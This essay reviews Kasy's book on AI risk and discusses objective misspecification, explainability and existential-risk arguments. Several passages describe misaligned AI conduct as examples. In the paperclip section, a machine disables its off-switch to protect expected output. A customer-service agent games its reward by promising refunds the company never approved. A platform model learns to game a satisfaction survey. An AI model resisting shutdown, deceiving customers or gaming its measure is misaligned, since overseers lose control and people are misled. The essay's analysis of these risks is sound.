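Kasy's policy brief divides the public debate into two camps, with labels from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. "Boomers" expect machines with general intelligence to cure cancer and solve climate change, while "doomers" expect them to eliminate humanity in order to preserve themselves. Kasy argues that both camps assume that AI's arrival is inevitable, that intelligence is one-dimensional, that there is a threshold of human intelligence, and that AI will improve itself exponentially once it crosses that threshold.

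His objection is partly political. If AI is a "self-improving force of nature", a phrase Tao quotes from the book, then no company is responsible for building it and nobody can tell a company to stop. In his slides for the book, Kasy asks whether technology firms spread such stories on purpose. Even if they do, the stories could still be true, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Autor agrees with Kasy that people who talk about value alignment wrongly treat AI's harms as engineering failures. His first example is Facebook, whose algorithms maximize engagement and profit, as the company designed them to. If they also spread misinformation or harm teenagers, Autor says, the company regards that as someone else's problem. His second example is Musk's explanation that Grok produced Nazi propaganda because it was "too compliant to user prompts". Autor compares this to the Wizard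 of Oz telling his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain.

Facebook is a better example than Grok of harm that comes from an owner's goals, because its feed gets the clicks that the company asked for. Autor doesn't show that Musk's company asked for Nazi propaganda. The company may have trained Grok to suit Musk's tastes without intending it to produce propaganda, in which case the harm would come from both the owner's goals and the model's unexpected behaviour.

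### The number in the paperclip story

Kasy's remark about a number that some human picks does not refute the argument for existential risk, because the best-known version of that argument starts with such a number. In that version, which Kasy himself retells in his 2024 chapter, Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People don't want infinitely many paperclips, so they might turn the AI off, and it eliminates them to prevent this.

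The machine could resist being switched off without fearing death. Suppose it will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off before it makes any. Its expected output is 900. If disabling the switch would take as much effort as making 50 paperclips, doing so would raise the expected output to 950, making it the better plan by the measure its owner chose.

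The story requires a machine that can make plans and reach its own switch. Software that ranks posts can do neither, so Kasy has good reason to dismiss the story for most of the systems he discusses. But that reason depends on what current software can do, which could change.

Kasy took the underlying problem more seriously in the 2024 chapter. He set aside the idea of an intelligence explosion, but wrote that milder variants of the paperclip danger were already relevant. For instance, an employment agency might use software that maximizes the share of its proposed matches that end in a job. If the agency also penalizes people who refuse a match, it may push them into work below their skills.

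He used a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to explain the difficulty. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, large bonuses for those parts draw effort away from the others, as when teachers whose pay depends on test results teach to the test.

An invented tutoring app shows why a better optimizer can make this worse. The app picks whichever lesson plan raises test marks most:

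| Lesson plan | Gain in marks | Gain in understanding (unmeasured) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Exercises | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Drilling past papers | 9 | −6 | 3 |

A weak program that finds only the first two plans will choose exercises, which are nearly as good as discussion. A stronger program also finds drilling and chooses it.

Russell has promoted inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, so nobody has to write them down. Kasy answers that this method can adjust the weights a machine gives to things it can measure, but cannot learn about things the machine can't measure. He concludes that there may be many settings where people should not use powerful optimizers at all.

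The app's maker, the school and the parents might all want pupils to understand the subject, so there need not be a conflict of interest. The book's introduction says that the solution to the problems of AI ethics and safety "can only be democratic control", but a school council that voted for understanding would still have no way to measure it.

### When a model learns something else

Tao argues that even if people write down exactly the objective they want, a trained system may not follow it. Machine behaviour can therefore be, in his words, "a relatively autonomous source of risk" even when everyone knows the objective.

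One of his examples is a system that predicts exam results and may rely on hidden proxies or chance correlations. Suppose a college's records show that students who submit homework after 11 p.m. tend to get low marks, because many of them have evening jobs. A model learns to predict low marks for anyone who submits after 11. The college then moves its deadline from early evening to midnight, nearly everyone submits after 11, and the model predicts that good students will fail. Cross-validation would not have caught the mistake, because the records held back for testing came from the years with the old deadline.

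In Jacobin, Galanis describes an algorithm that denied thousands of black applicants fair mortgage approvals in 2019. He calls this a design choice that reflected the priorities of profit-driven companies. The rejections alone don't show whether he is right. A lender loses business whenever it rejects someone who would have repaid, so a model that relied on a misleading proxy could have hurt both the applicants and the lender.

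Such surprises can arise even more easily with language models. According to Kasy, their training rewards a weighted combination of predicting the next word and producing answers that human raters like. Developers may want honest answers, but a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one will reward both.

Kasy can defend his claim by pointing to the word "usually", since Tao doesn't estimate how often learned behaviour causes harm. But Kasy's introduction gives examples of harmful objectives without counting AI harms by cause. Even if he is right about which cause is more common, the rarer one could do more damage.

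### What the public needs to understand

The same disagreement runs through the debate about explainability, or how far people can understand an AI system. Kasy distinguishes three things that someone might explain:

- The decision function is the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers may approximate a complicated rule with a simple one.
- An individual decision can be explained by what would have changed it, such as another year of experience on a job application.
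- The decision problem consists of the objective, the available actions and the data.

Kasy thinks democratic control depends on explaining the decision problem. The reviewer for Spring Magazine goes further and says that explaining the decision function is useful to engineers "and no one else". Kasy's slides suggest otherwise, since they list "incompletely specified objectives" as the motive for explaining decision functions. Parents who knew only that the tutoring app maximized test marks might approve of it. They would not discover the drilling unless they found out how the app chose lessons.

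In a passage Autor quotes, Kasy writes that the choice among supervised learning algorithms matters little because "they will all give roughly the same predictions". That may be true on average, but the choice can matter a great deal to individuals. If two hiring models each classify 950 of 1,000 applicants correctly, they can still disagree about as many as 100 people. They may also disagree more on cases unlike those in their training data.

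Autor's comparison with voting on the right of way at a crossing supports Kasy only in part, because pedestrians also need cars to have working brakes, and voters leave checking the brakes to inspectors.

Tao points out that a company can publish a network's objective, data, code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) without making the network's decisions understandable. If companies disclosed their objectives, as Kasy proposes, inspectors would therefore learn what a company wanted its model to do, but not whether the model had learned to do it.

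Kasy's 2024 chapter offers a partial answer. An inspector can rerun a hiring model with one fact about the applicant changed, whereas a human manager can't reliably say what she would have decided otherwise. Kasy adds that it is easy to tell the public how well a system scores on its objective. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour even when nobody understands the network, if the inspector thinks to test the right situations.

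### The arguments of people who fear catastrophe

The people most worried about existential risk seem to have ignored Kasy's book. No review has turned up on LessWrong or the EA Forum, two websites where they often debate, or in safety researchers' newsletters. Kasy's own list of coverage included none as of May 2026. The writers below do not mention Kasy, but their general arguments bear on the assumptions he attributes to doomers.

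Of the assumptions Kasy attributes to people who warn that AI could end humanity, inevitability fits them worst. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. The book's title is a conditional, and warning people not to build something would have little point if they had no choice. Kasy's criticism applies better to companies that say they must build AI because China will.

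The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He also observes that the models best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just short of human ability.

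Such correlations don't make intelligence one-dimensional, but Alexander's argument requires only that later models be better at most things that matter. This part of his case doesn't depend on exponential self-improvement either, and it treats human ability as just one more level for the models to pass.

Another reason Kasy expects limits is that companies are running out of text. He writes in the policy brief that training on mathematics and coding problems, or giving models more computing power per question, "will not overcome the fundamental limits of scaling". That forecast already looks too pessimistic for mathematics. Alexander recalls that early GPT models could not add one trophy to two, and reports that an internal OpenAI model has now solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in fluid flow.

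Kasy's brief suggests a possible explanation. Programs mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, which gave them as much data as they needed. A computer can check a mathematical proof much as it can score a game, so mathematics may be more like Go than like macroeconomic forecasting. Forecasters, as Kasy notes, have only one aftermath of the 2008 crisis to learn from.

More capable machines would not necessarily have harmful goals. But Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is that superintelligence would give its users enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, even if no machine went rogue. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole because they find rogue machines implausible.

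Kasy comes close to this mistake when he tells the Stone Center that the issue is not HAL or Skynet but tools that people use for their own ends. Someone could use an obedient AI to design a biological weapon. Kasy says the important conflicts are between people, and this would be one of them, but it could still be catastrophic.

### How the two dangers combine

An owner's goals and a model's unexpected behaviour can both contribute to the same harm, as they may have done with Grok. In a simpler, invented example, a company trains an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to settle customers' complaints. The training rewards the agent whenever a customer says the problem is solved. The agent learns to promise refunds the company never approved, because customers who expect money stop complaining. This behaviour is hard to explain as serving the owner's interests, since it leaves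 the company with angry customers and perhaps a lawsuit.

The owner's goals still matter, because the company chose how much to spend on testing the agent and when to release it. If it released the agent early to avoid losing business, the false promises are a technical failure, but the release is the kind of decision Kasy describes, and the customers had no say in it.

Reducing one danger can leave the other untouched or make it worse. A perfectly obedient model would not promise false refunds, but it would more reliably screen out job applicants likely to become parents if an employer wanted that. Nielsen worries that even well-meant work on alignment speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Democratic control can improve a model's assigned goal without ensuring that the model pursues it. If a council told a platform to maximize how well users later judged they had spent their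 time, and the platform measured this with a survey, a model could learn to show people cheerful posts just before the survey.

Kasy's remedy could still help with both dangers if it covered the decision to deploy a system as well as the choice of its objective. His 2023 slides list not using AI in some consequential settings as a possible solution. To decide sensibly whether to deploy a system, the people affected would need test results and incident reports, which a rule about disclosing objectives would not give them.
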